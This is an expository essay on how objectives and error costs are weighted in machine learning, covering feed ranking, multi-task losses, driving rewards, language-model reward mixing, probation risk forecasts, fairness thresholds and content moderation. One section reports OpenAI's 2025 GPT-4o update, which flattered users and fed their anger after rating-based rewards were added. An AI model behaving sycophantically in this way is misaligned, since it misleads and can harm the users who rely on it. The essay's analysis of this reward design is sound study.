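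Not every experiment finds an effect. Milli and colleagues cite a large study of Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking algorithm did not significantly change polarisation over periods of up to three months. Piccardi and colleagues think the changes in such studies, like showing posts in chronological order, were too blunt to affect the content that matters. None of these studies can show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once, because people would then start writing different posts.

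### What people do and what they say they want

Platforms can defend engagement ranking by arguing that behaviour reveals what people want. On this view, users answering a survey may describe what they wish they read rather than what they enjoy. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Behavioural data is also plentiful, whereas most users rarely answer a survey or press a button such as "not interested".

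The evidence supports part of this defence. The likes and reposts in Epstein and colleagues' study matched people's values well, and Milli and colleagues' participants slightly preferred the engagement feed overall. But some actions are much better evidence of what people want than others. Someone who replies to an infuriating post does not necessarily want to see more like it. The argument from behaviour therefore cannot justify a particular weight for replies, whether 5 or 13.5.

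*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually choose with those based on what they would ideally choose. People were more likely to pick the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they felt the second kind was a better use of their time and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company that evaluates its weights using a week of clicks could therefore miss an improvement in how many users stay.

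Ranking by stated preference also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues built each participant a feed of the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. This feed contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in partisan content came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the amount of hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. When the team broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without favouring the reader's own side more. A real platform has thousands of posts to choose from, so it might find civil posts from opponents that were missing from these 20.

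Users could also set the weights themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed that scores posts by the values they express and lets each person decide how much each value counts. In one experiment, 141 people compared pairs of feeds built from posts in their own X feeds and tried to identify which one had been ranked by a value they cared about. Such controls are of little use if people can't see what they do. Across the paper's experiments, people could use the controls to build feeds that reflected the values they wanted.

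Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a similar browser extension and acknowledges that it could produce feeds that only echo their users' tastes. Epstein told 404 Media that such "value echo chambers" were a frightening prospect, but speculated that many people want to see a range of views. A platform that offered these controls would also have to choose the starting weights, and many users would probably never change them.

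## How are several training objectives weighed against each other?

A network for a driverless car may have to recognise the objects in a camera image and estimate how far away they are. Each task has its own loss, but training can minimise only one number, so engineers usually add the losses together:

total loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …

This is scalarisation, which social media feeds also use to rank posts. The ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their losses. If recognition has weight 2 and distance has weight 1, a change that lowers the recognition loss by 0.1 is worthwhile as long as it raises the distance loss by less than 0.2.

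### Which trade-offs can a weighted sum reach?

A model is Pareto optimal if no other available model is better on one task without being worse on another. The losses of all such models form the Pareto frontier. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, explain that minimising a weighted sum of the losses with positive weights always gives a Pareto optimal model. Every Pareto optimal model can be found this way only under certain conditions, such as when every loss is convex (bowl-shaped). The losses of deep networks are not convex, so there may be Pareto optimal models that no choice of weights can find.

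Suppose engineers can choose between three models.

| | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Model B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Model C | 9 | 1 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

All three models are Pareto optimal, but no choice of weights gives model B the lowest total. Its weighted total is always 6, while the lower of the totals for A and C is never above 5. On a graph of the two losses, B lies above the straight line between A and C, in a non-convex part of the frontier. An engineer who wanted the balanced model could instead minimise the larger of the two losses, which is 6 for B and 9 for the others.

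Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that this can happen in simple linear networks whose shared layer is too narrow to fit every task as well as possible. The models that weighted sums miss tend to be the balanced ones. If the network is wide enough, one model can be best at every task and the weights stop mattering. Hu and colleagues also suggest randomising between models. Using A and C half the time each gives an average loss of 5 on each task, which is better than B, but each prediction still comes from a model that favours one task.

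### Metres and centimetres

A weight can only be interpreted if the units of its loss are known. Suppose an engineer weights the average distance error and the recognition loss equally and compares two models.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Distance error | 0.5 m | 0.4 m |
| Recognition loss | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Total, distance in metres | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Total, distance in centimetres | 50.4 | 40.6 |

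Model D has the lower total loss when distance is measured in metres, and model E has the lower total when it is measured in centimetres, although both weights are 1 in each case. In metres, 0.1 of recognition loss adds as much to the total as 10 cm of distance error, but in centimetres it adds only as much as 1 mm. After switching to centimetres, the engineer could restore the original priorities with a weight of 0.01 on the distance loss, or 0.0001 if that loss were squared error.

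*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes how, when losses have equal weights but very different scales, training reduces almost only the largest loss until that loss is nearly minimized.

Some differences between losses are harder to correct. In *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*, Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of raising a loss to the fourth power. For a positive loss, this never changes which of two models is better at that task. But it changes how much the task counts relative to the others by an amount that depends on the size of the loss, so no fixed weight can undo it. Their method uses only the direction in which each task would change the model, which such transformations do not affect.

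### How engineers set the weights

The simplest approach is to give every loss a weight of 1 or adjust the weights by hand until the results look right. It is more systematic to train the model with many sets of weights and keep the best. Manual adjustment and systematic search can both be slow because each trial often takes days, as Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017) note in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*.

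Kendall and colleagues proposed learning the weights during training. For two tasks that predict quantities, they minimise

L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/(2σ₂²) + ln(σ₁σ₂),

where σ₁ and σ₂ estimate how noisy each task is. A noisier task gets a smaller weight, and the last term stops the network from declaring every task hopelessly noisy. For given losses, the best value of σ₁² is L₁ itself, so the weight on L₁ becomes 1/(2L₁). Switching from metres to centimetres makes a squared loss 10,000 times larger and its weight 10,000 times smaller, which solves the problem of units.

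This method still sets a trade-off between the losses. Substituting the best values of σ₁ and σ₂ turns the formula into ½ ln L₁ + ½ ln L₂ plus a constant, so a 1% reduction in one loss counts as much as a 1% reduction in the other. That may be a sensible default for a researcher who wants good results on every task, but it doesn't reflect how much harm each kind of error does. In a test on small street images, the learned weights gave a depth error of 0.533 pixels, compared with 0.573 to 0.664 for a range of fixed weights.

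Other methods work with gradients. A task's gradient describes how small changes to the model's adjustable numbers would affect that task's loss, and a task with large gradients can dominate training. GradNorm adjusts the weight on each task's loss to keep the gradients at similar sizes. PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with another task's, while MGDA looks for a step that improves every task. These methods are meant to keep any one task from dominating, so engineers who consider one task more important need another way to express that.

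### Do elaborate methods beat fixed weights?

Two papers in 2022 cast doubt on the benefits of these methods. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of them with simply adding up the losses, on image recognition and reinforcement learning tasks. No method consistently beat the simple sum when training also used standard techniques against overfitting. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the more elaborate methods had looked better partly because those methods also reduce overfitting.

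Xin and colleagues tuned the fixed weights instead. They trained translation models from English into two languages, varying French's share of the training examples from 10% to 90%. With French and Chinese, every elaborate method reached a trade-off between the two languages that a fixed share could also achieve. Most of the adaptive weights barely changed during training. When French was paired with Romanian, which had far fewer examples, one fixed mix of about 30% and 70% was best for both languages on new text, and the elaborate methods did worse.

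They also showed how easily an experiment can favour a new method. Results varied six to seven times as much across just three learning rates (the size of each training step) as across repeated runs with different random seeds. The ranking of methods also depended on the evaluation weights. MGDA was the best of three methods if French counted for 90% of the score, but the worst if the two languages counted equally. Using the extra computing power for a larger model improved results in both languages.

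Later work supports tuned weights more than equal ones. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on street scenes (CityScapes), indoor scenes (NYUv2) and a large driving dataset (NuScenes). The table shows the average drop in performance compared with training a separate network for each task, so negative values are improvements.

| Method | CityScapes | NYUv2 | NuScenes |
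|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10.6% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Best of 20 sets of fixed weights | −1.4% | −6.7% | −0.4% |
| Learned uncertainty | 5.7% | −3.1% | 1.0% |
| GradNorm | 12.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| FairGrad, a newer gradient method | 0.7% | −6.4% | 0.7% |
| AutoScale | 0.0% | −5.7% | −0.4% |

The best fixed weights performed best on all three datasets, though partly by luck, since they were picked from 20 attempts. They are also slow to find, because one training run on NuScenes takes 156 hours. AutoScale, the team's own method, uses the first fifth of a single run to find weights that keep the tasks' gradients well balanced, then holds those weights constant.

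The average in the table is itself a weighted sum. On NYUv2, equal weights reduced one measure of depth error by 15% but raised the average error in surface angles by 13%. Whether these changes nearly cancel out depends on what the network is for. A robot that grips objects might need accurate angles more than accurate depths.

### How many kilometres between crashes?

The choice of weights matters more when one of the objectives is avoiding injury. Researchers often train driving systems in simulators by reinforcement learning, with a reward that adds up points for progress, speed, comfort and collisions. For such rewards, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculates the crash rate at which driving earns the same average reward as staying parked. The calculation compares three trips: one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway, and one in which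 the car stays parked.

One example from Knox and colleagues is a system for crossing intersections. Its reward is −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. They assume that a successful crossing covers about 20 metres in four seconds, and that a car that stays parked reaches the time limit after 20 seconds.

| Trip | Calculation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
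| Succeeds | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |
| Stays parked | 100 × (−0.01) | −1.0 |

If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and staying parked are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, so p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835.

That is about five successful crossings for every crash. Adding the half-crossing before the crash gives about 5.6 crossings of 20 metres each, or about 110 metres per collision. Under this reward, a car that crashes slightly less often than once every 110 metres scores higher than one that never moves.

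Knox and colleagues could make these comparisons for nine published reward functions. Seven gave a higher total to the trip that crashes halfway than to staying parked. None required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest allowed a crash about every kilometre, or 2,000 times as often as that estimate. For the intersection reward to require driving as safe as the drunk teenager's, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000, with everything else unchanged.

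These numbers probably don't reflect anyone's view of how bad a crash is. The eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had all adjusted them by trial and error until the system learned to drive satisfactorily. Units may explain some of the strangest values. In the reward from the paper that introduced CARLA, a popular driving simulator, a metre of progress adds one point, while total collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracts 0.00002. That weight would make more sense if damage were measured in much smaller units, so that a serious crash produced a very large number.

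A practical argument for mild crash penalties is that a system that has only begun to learn crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a system that already drives fairly well, or gradually raising the penalty to its proper value as the driving improves. They also propose stating rewards in money, which would make the relative weights of the objectives easier to check.

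Researchers still set such rewards by hand. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses weights of 1.5 for progress, 0.5 for speed, −5 for a collision and 10 for arriving. If its coordinates are in metres, about 3.3 metres of progress offset the collision penalty, though a car that crashes would presumably also lose the reward for arriving.

### What does a language model's training reward?

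Developers of language models also combine objectives. They commonly collect people's judgments of which of two answers is better and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. Its scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Because a reward model is imperfect, developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × average of ln(new probability of the answer / starting probability).

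*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses a penalty of this kind to train a model that searches for information. The coefficient β sets how much reward the penalty subtracts for each unit of drift. If two answers were equally likely at the start and one earns one more point of reward, the best trade-off makes that answer e^(1/β) times as likely as the other. This is 2.7 times if β is 1 and about 22,000 times if β is 0.1. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so the right value of β again depends on the units of the reward.

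Developers often score helpfulness and safety separately. If they combine the scores in a weighted sum, a high enough helpfulness score can make up for a low safety score. Suppose one answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, and another scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, the safer answer has the higher total, 13 to 11. If safety has half the weight of helpfulness, the other answer has the higher total, 10 to 9.

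### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes a model's increased sycophancy after an update to how the company combined its rewards. OpenAI trains its models with several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and says their relative weighting shapes the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy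 in check".

Adding a signal can have this effect even if the old signal's weight stays the same. In this invented example, the primary signal has a weight of 1.

| | Primary signal | User rating | Total, rating weight 0.5 | Total, rating weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.40 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall when the rating's weight is above 0.75. Developers who tested each signal separately might not notice this problem, because the ratings are usually useful. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

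OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases. Even so, the ratings have the same weakness as likes and replies in a social media feed, since what people respond to is not always good for them.

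### When changing the weights does not change the priorities

Some recent work suggests that a language model's training may not closely follow the weights its developers give to different rewards. GRPO, a popular method, generates several answers to each question and adds up each answer's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Decomposer* (2026) explains that a reward that varies a lot can dominate this calculation even if the others have substantial weights.

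Another problem, identified in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), is that GRPO can give an answer that meets two objectives no more credit than one that meets only one. Suppose two answers are compared on two rewards, each 0 or 1. GRPO converts totals of 0 and 1 to −0.71 and 0.71, and it converts totals of 0 and 2 to the same values. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. A small model trained to use software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

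Normalising each objective separately also changes their relative weights. If 15 of 16 answers are safe, the gap between a safe and an unsafe answer becomes 4.0 after normalising, but if eight are safe, it becomes 1.9. As with balanced class weights, a failure's rarity affects its implied weight, whether or not rare failures are more harmful.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the weights on rewards control which one a model prioritizes. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response below 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the share of overlong responses changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Shortening responses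 is much easier than solving harder problems, so the model learned to do that first under almost any weighting.

Changing the structure of the reward worked better. When the model earned the length reward only for correct answers, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this change, lowering the weight on length also made responses steadily longer, as expected.

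### Limits instead of weights

Engineers can also set a limit on one objective and optimise another within it. For example, they might make a language model as helpful as possible while keeping harmful answers below 1%. *Position* (2025) argues for replacing fixed penalties with constraints of this kind. In the usual method, the weight on safety becomes a multiplier λ that changes during training:

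new λ = old λ + step size × (current rate of harm − limit), but never below zero.

λ rises while the model produces too many harmful answers, which gives safety more weight, and falls when the model is within the limit. Researchers have used such methods to limit the size of image networks, enforce fairness across 100 subgroups and set safety thresholds for language models.

A limit is easier to discuss than a weight because people can debate whether 1% is acceptable without knowing the scale of the reward model's scores. A limit also still applies when another signal is added to the sum, provided training can satisfy it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI adopted a similar principle for releases, committing to block a launch over problems such as deception or personality even if user tests look good.

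Constraints do not remove every difficulty with weighted sums. In the example with three models, requiring a loss of at most 7 on task 1 and minimising the loss on task 2 would make model B the best choice. But the method still minimises a weighted sum for any given λ, so it could swing between A and C without settling on B. Someone also has to choose the limit. Under a 1% limit on harmful answers, rates of 0.9% and 0.1% would be equally acceptable, but any drop in helpfulness would be justified to get from 1.1% to 1%.

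## How are error costs set when someone sets them deliberately?

Anyone who deliberately sets a weight, limit or threshold has to decide how much worse one mistake is than another. Few people have such a number ready, but several methods can help them find one.

### Five ways to find a cost ratio

The simplest way to set error costs is to ask people how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed case. The answer can go straight into a cost matrix, but people can easily answer without thinking about what either error involves.

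Another way is to ask someone at what probability they would act, and calculate the cost ratio from that threshold. If a doctor would start treatment at a 10% risk, the implied ratio of the cost of a missed case to that of an unnecessary treatment is 9:1. This method suits people who already work with risks, but its results are imprecise when the threshold is low. Acting at 2% implies a ratio of 49:1 and acting at 1% implies 99:1, yet few people have a firm sense of the difference between those risks. Decision curves partly avoid this problem because they cover a range of thresholds.

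Analysts can also infer error costs from people's past decisions. Wheeler, in *How wide to make the net in actuarial tools?*, considers reviewing the people with the highest risk scores. In his example, reviewing the top 1,000 is worthwhile only if a missed case costs at least 32⅓ times as much as a false alarm, a ratio that implies about 30 of the 1,000 are true cases. A police department that reviews them all acts as if its ratio were at least that high. But it might have stopped at 1,000 because it ran out of analysts, or gone that far because it overestimated the risks, so its decisions are weak evidence of its priorities.

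In metric elicitation, people compare confusion matrices, tables that count each kind of right and wrong prediction. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) defines the task as recovering a person's unknown metric, to within a small error, from as few comparisons as possible. Suppose one classifier misses 20 ill people and raises 50 false alarms, while another misses 10 and raises 150. Someone who prefers the second considers a missed case at least 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If the ratio is between 1 and 100, this answer rules out everything below 10, and the next question can split the remaining range at about 32. Seven consistent answers would narrow the ratio to within about 4%. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) extends the approach to more than two classes, where each kind of error can have its own cost.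 The method assumes that the person has a fixed metric in mind, and it will produce a precise number even if their answers depend on the wording or order of the questions.

The ratio can be calculated from estimates of how bad each outcome is, measured in money, deaths or another unit. Wynants and colleagues got their 16:1 ratio for ovarian tumours this way. This method takes more work, but critics can challenge each estimate separately. It also accounts for how much good the action does, which people easily forget. If supervising a violent offender prevents only one attack in five, identifying that offender in advance avoids a fifth of the harm, and a ratio of 10:1 falls to 2:1 or less.

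People's answers vary with the question. In a survey experiment, 575 Americans chose cost ratios for tools that predict crime. They accepted more false alarms than missed cases, but chose lower ratios than existing tools use. Their answers depended on the severity of the offence, which is reasonable, but also on how comfortable they were with numbers. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that some people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, so asking people to compare tables may give a different ratio from asking them to price outcomes.

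### Philadelphia's murder forecasts

In 2005, Philadelphia's probation department asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of the roughly 50,000 people it supervised were likely to commit murder. Each officer had 150 to 200 cases, and the department wanted to concentrate its services on the most dangerous people. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team built the forecasts. Only 1.1% of the people in the training data faced a charge of murder or attempted murder within two years.

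The researchers asked officials how costly each kind of error would be. The officials considered a missed murderer very costly but were not especially troubled by false alarms, which would mainly mean providing extra services that "might be a good idea regardless". When the researchers pushed for a number, the officials broadly agreed that a missed murderer was about 10 times as costly as a false alarm.

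Seed (2009) objected in *The use of cost information when defining critical values* that the forecasts did not follow this ratio. The table shows the results on the test data.

| | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder forecasts | 198 | 2,193 | 4,173 |
| Flag nobody | 348 | 0 | 3,480 |

By the officials' own 10:1 ratio, the forecasts were worse than flagging nobody. At that ratio, flagging a group of people reduces the total cost of errors only if more than 1 in 11 of them (9.1%) face such a charge, but only 150 of the 2,343 people the model flagged (6.4%) did. Seed thought the researchers had confused a ratio of costs with a ratio of errors, since the model made about 11 times as many false alarms as misses.

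The two ratios can be very different. In the earlier hospital example, flagging model A's higher-risk group produces 60 false alarms and 60 missed cases, a ratio of 1:1. But this policy is best for any cost ratio up to about 12:1, because everyone in the lower-risk group has a risk of only 7.5%. The number of errors depends on how the risks are distributed, as well as on how bad each error is.

Seed calculated correctly but assumed that a false alarm meant keeping someone in prison unnecessarily. Berk and colleagues said the forecasts were not meant for deciding who should go to prison. If false alarms were as mild as the officials believed, a higher ratio might have been reasonable. Above about 15:1, using the forecasts is better than flagging nobody.

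### From 10:1 to 2.6:1

The department began using forecasts for every new case in 2009. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes three successive models, which sorted probationers by the most serious offence each was predicted to commit within two years. "High risk" meant a prediction of murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime.

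Department leaders again started with a ratio of 10:1, but the resulting model labelled far more people high risk than their officers could supervise. The department could handle at most about 15% of its cases at that level. After several more attempts, it settled on a model that made 2.6 false alarms for every missed serious offender. The table shows that model's results on 119,935 cases, with each part of the model tested on data that was not used to build it.

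| Forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offence only | No new offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 7,112 | 4,553 | 7,147 |
| Moderate risk | 2,248 | 23,000 | 14,867 |
| Low risk | 2,220 | 9,601 | 49,187 |

There were 11,700 false alarms for serious offending and 4,468 misses. Barnes and Hyatt conclude that the department considered a miss about 2.6 times as costly as a false alarm, but they are again treating a ratio of errors as a ratio of costs. The high-risk label does better than flagging nobody or everybody at any cost ratio between about 1.6:1 and 22:1, so these data are compatible with both 2.6:1 and 10:1.

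The distinction matters more for an older group of 15,088 cases from 2001, which the researchers had kept separate. There the model found only 35% of the serious offenders, compared with 61% in the first sample. It made 472 correct high-risk forecasts and 1,781 false alarms, so it was better than flagging nobody only if a miss was at least 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm. The forecasts were therefore worth having at a ratio of 10:1 but not at 2.6:1. Some of the false alarms may have been early, since 45% of the high-risk cases led to a serious charge within eight years, compared with 14% of the low-risk cases.

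The ratio fell because the department had too few officers, not because its leaders had changed their minds about violent crime. A department that can closely supervise only 15% of its cases can pick the 15% with the highest risk without using a cost ratio. The ratio would be more useful for deciding whether to hire more officers. Barnes told the National Institute of Justice that balancing the errors "is not the job of the team's statisticians", because an agency's leaders have to live with the consequences. That seems right, but the leaders also needed to know that the final figure was a count of errors, not a measure of harm.

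### Were the false alarms cheap?

In a later trial, the department randomly assigned 832 men whom the model had labelled high risk to intensive or ordinary supervision (Hyatt and Barnes, 2015). Within a year, 40.5% of the men under intensive supervision and 41.6% of those under ordinary supervision faced new charges. Rates of violent offences did not differ significantly either. But the share who absconded was 11.2 percentage points higher under intensive supervision, and the share who spent time in the county jail was 12.3 points higher.

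These results undermine the officials' estimates of both costs. A false alarm could lead to jail, and the trial found no sign that identifying a real offender prevented a crime. Clearing a dangerous person may therefore have been no worse than flagging one. If so, Elkan's second condition for a reasonable cost matrix fails, and the best policy is to flag nobody. The trial lasted only a year and tested supervision focused on control, so adding treatment might have helped. Hyatt and Barnes suggest cognitive behavioural therapy as promising.

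The cost of a false alarm can also rise when other people start using the label. The New York Times' *An Algorithm That Grants Freedom, or Takes It Away* (2020) describes an affidavit in which a former Philadelphia probation officer said that when someone labelled high risk was arrested for a new crime, the probation office automatically told the jail not to release that person. A county spokesman denied this and said supervisors reviewed every such order. Berk said he had not designed the algorithm for that purpose. The newspaper also interviewed Darnell Gates, who had to visit a probation office every week and did not know that an algorithm had labelled him high risk.

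### One threshold for everyone?

About 72% of the men in the trial were Black, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government database of research on crime programmes. A cost ratio for the whole population does not show which people the errors will affect.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, study this problem for courts that decide whether to detain defendants before trial. They measure the value of a policy as the average of

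d × (p − c),

where d is 1 if the court detains the defendant and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c is the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining someone adds value only if p is greater than c, so the best policy applies the same threshold to everyone.

One common definition of fairness requires courts to detain equal shares of each racial group, and another requires equal false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best policy under either definition usually has a separate risk threshold for each group. For instance, a court might detain Black defendants whose risk is at least 20% and white defendants whose risk is at least 10%.

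In the earlier example, 33% of the people in group 1 who would not reoffend are flagged, against 11% in group 2. To reduce group 1's rate to 11%, a court would have to release about 33 of the 50 people with a 60% risk, of whom about 13 would not reoffend and 20 would. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that such trade-offs can be large in data from Broward County, Florida. But a single threshold can also produce large racial disparities. Among Broward County defendants who did not reoffend, the COMPAS system labelled Black defendants as risky more than twice as often as white defendants.

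The case for a single threshold also depends on c being the same for everyone. Detention may mean a few uncomfortable weeks for one defendant and the loss of a job, a home or custody of a child for another. If c is 0.1 for the first person and 0.3 for the second, the same formula gives them thresholds of 10% and 30%, without any added fairness rule. If detention tends to do more harm in one racial group, the average thresholds will also differ between groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that they assume equal costs. They say dropping this assumption would not significantly affect their formal results, but that individual costs are hard to estimate in practice. Their measure also leaves out long-term effects, such as the effect on a neighbourhood when courts detain many of its residents.

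More recent work shows other ways groups can end up with different thresholds. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), the best cut-off on a score depends on the costs and on the risk that the score indicates in each group. If a score of 6 indicates a 20% risk in one group and a 30% risk in another, a single threshold on risk requires two cut-offs on the score. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) finds that the best available trade-offs between a decision-maker's interests and fairness use a separate threshold for each group. In one of its examples, a training method produces such thresholds without access to the group label.

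A cost matrix can leave out some people's losses. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* considers a matrix with no cost for rejecting anyone, which suits lending and hiring because nobody observes how rejected applicants would have done. With this matrix, a bank counts its losses on bad loans but not the harm to people it wrongly refuses.

### Uber's one-second delay

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a setting called action suppression. When avoiding a collision required very hard or sudden braking, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator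 when the delay began. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, partly because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then waited one second, during which the car travelled nearly 19 metres. By then a collision was unavoidable within Uber's braking limits. The software was not designed to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

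Uber chose this trade-off and relied on the operator to make the delay safe. The operator was looking at a phone, which the NTSB considered the probable cause of the crash. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one.

Fortune (2018) reported in May the NTSB's preliminary finding that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report described the one-second delay. Uber later removed the delay and told investigators that false alarms had not increased. This suggests that the delay may have had little benefit, but the new tests had a top speed of 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before the crash.

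### Meta's higher bar for removing posts

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed posts. The filters would focus on illegal material and serious violations, and Meta would act on milder violations only after a user reported them. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff."

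Meta estimated in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when it was removing millions of items a day. The company said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, partly by raising thresholds and partly by switching off systems that made too many errors.

EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct also fell, from 7.4 million posts in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later. If 20% of the earlier removals had been mistakes, avoiding all of them would explain only about 1.5 million of the 4 million drop. The rest could reflect harmful posts that the filters now missed, posts that Meta's revised rules allowed, or fewer hateful posts overall. Meta said the amount of prohibited content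 had stayed about the same in most areas, but these figures do not show how many missed harmful posts it accepted for each mistaken removal it avoided.

Critics disagreed about the change. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) argued that Meta had not adequately explained why or how it would make the changes. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation made mistakes, and noted reports that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. Groups such as LGBTQ+ people can suffer from both kinds of error, because filters may remove their posts and miss abuse aimed at them.

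### OpenAI's rule for doubtful ages

OpenAI made the opposite choice about doubtful cases. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether a user was under 18 and apply its restrictions for minors when unsure. Adults whom the system misjudged could prove their age. OpenAI openly accepted more errors affecting adults to reduce errors affecting minors, but it did not say in the announcement what probability counted as doubt, so outsiders cannot work out the implied cost ratio.

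Letting users prove their age lowers the cost of a false alarm, in which the system flags an adult as a minor. This supports a lower threshold for flagging, although some adults will object to sharing an identity document or a photo of their face. Appeals correct only false alarms, because a minor whom the system mistakes for an adult has little reason to report the mistake.

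## How far does cost-sensitive learning anticipate the problem of specifying what an AI should do?

Training makes a system better at the objective its developers wrote down, which may differ from what they want. AI safety researchers call this mismatch the specification problem. They mostly discuss it in agents, systems such as robots that take a series of actions, but a cost matrix raises the same problem on a small scale because it is also a short statement of what matters.

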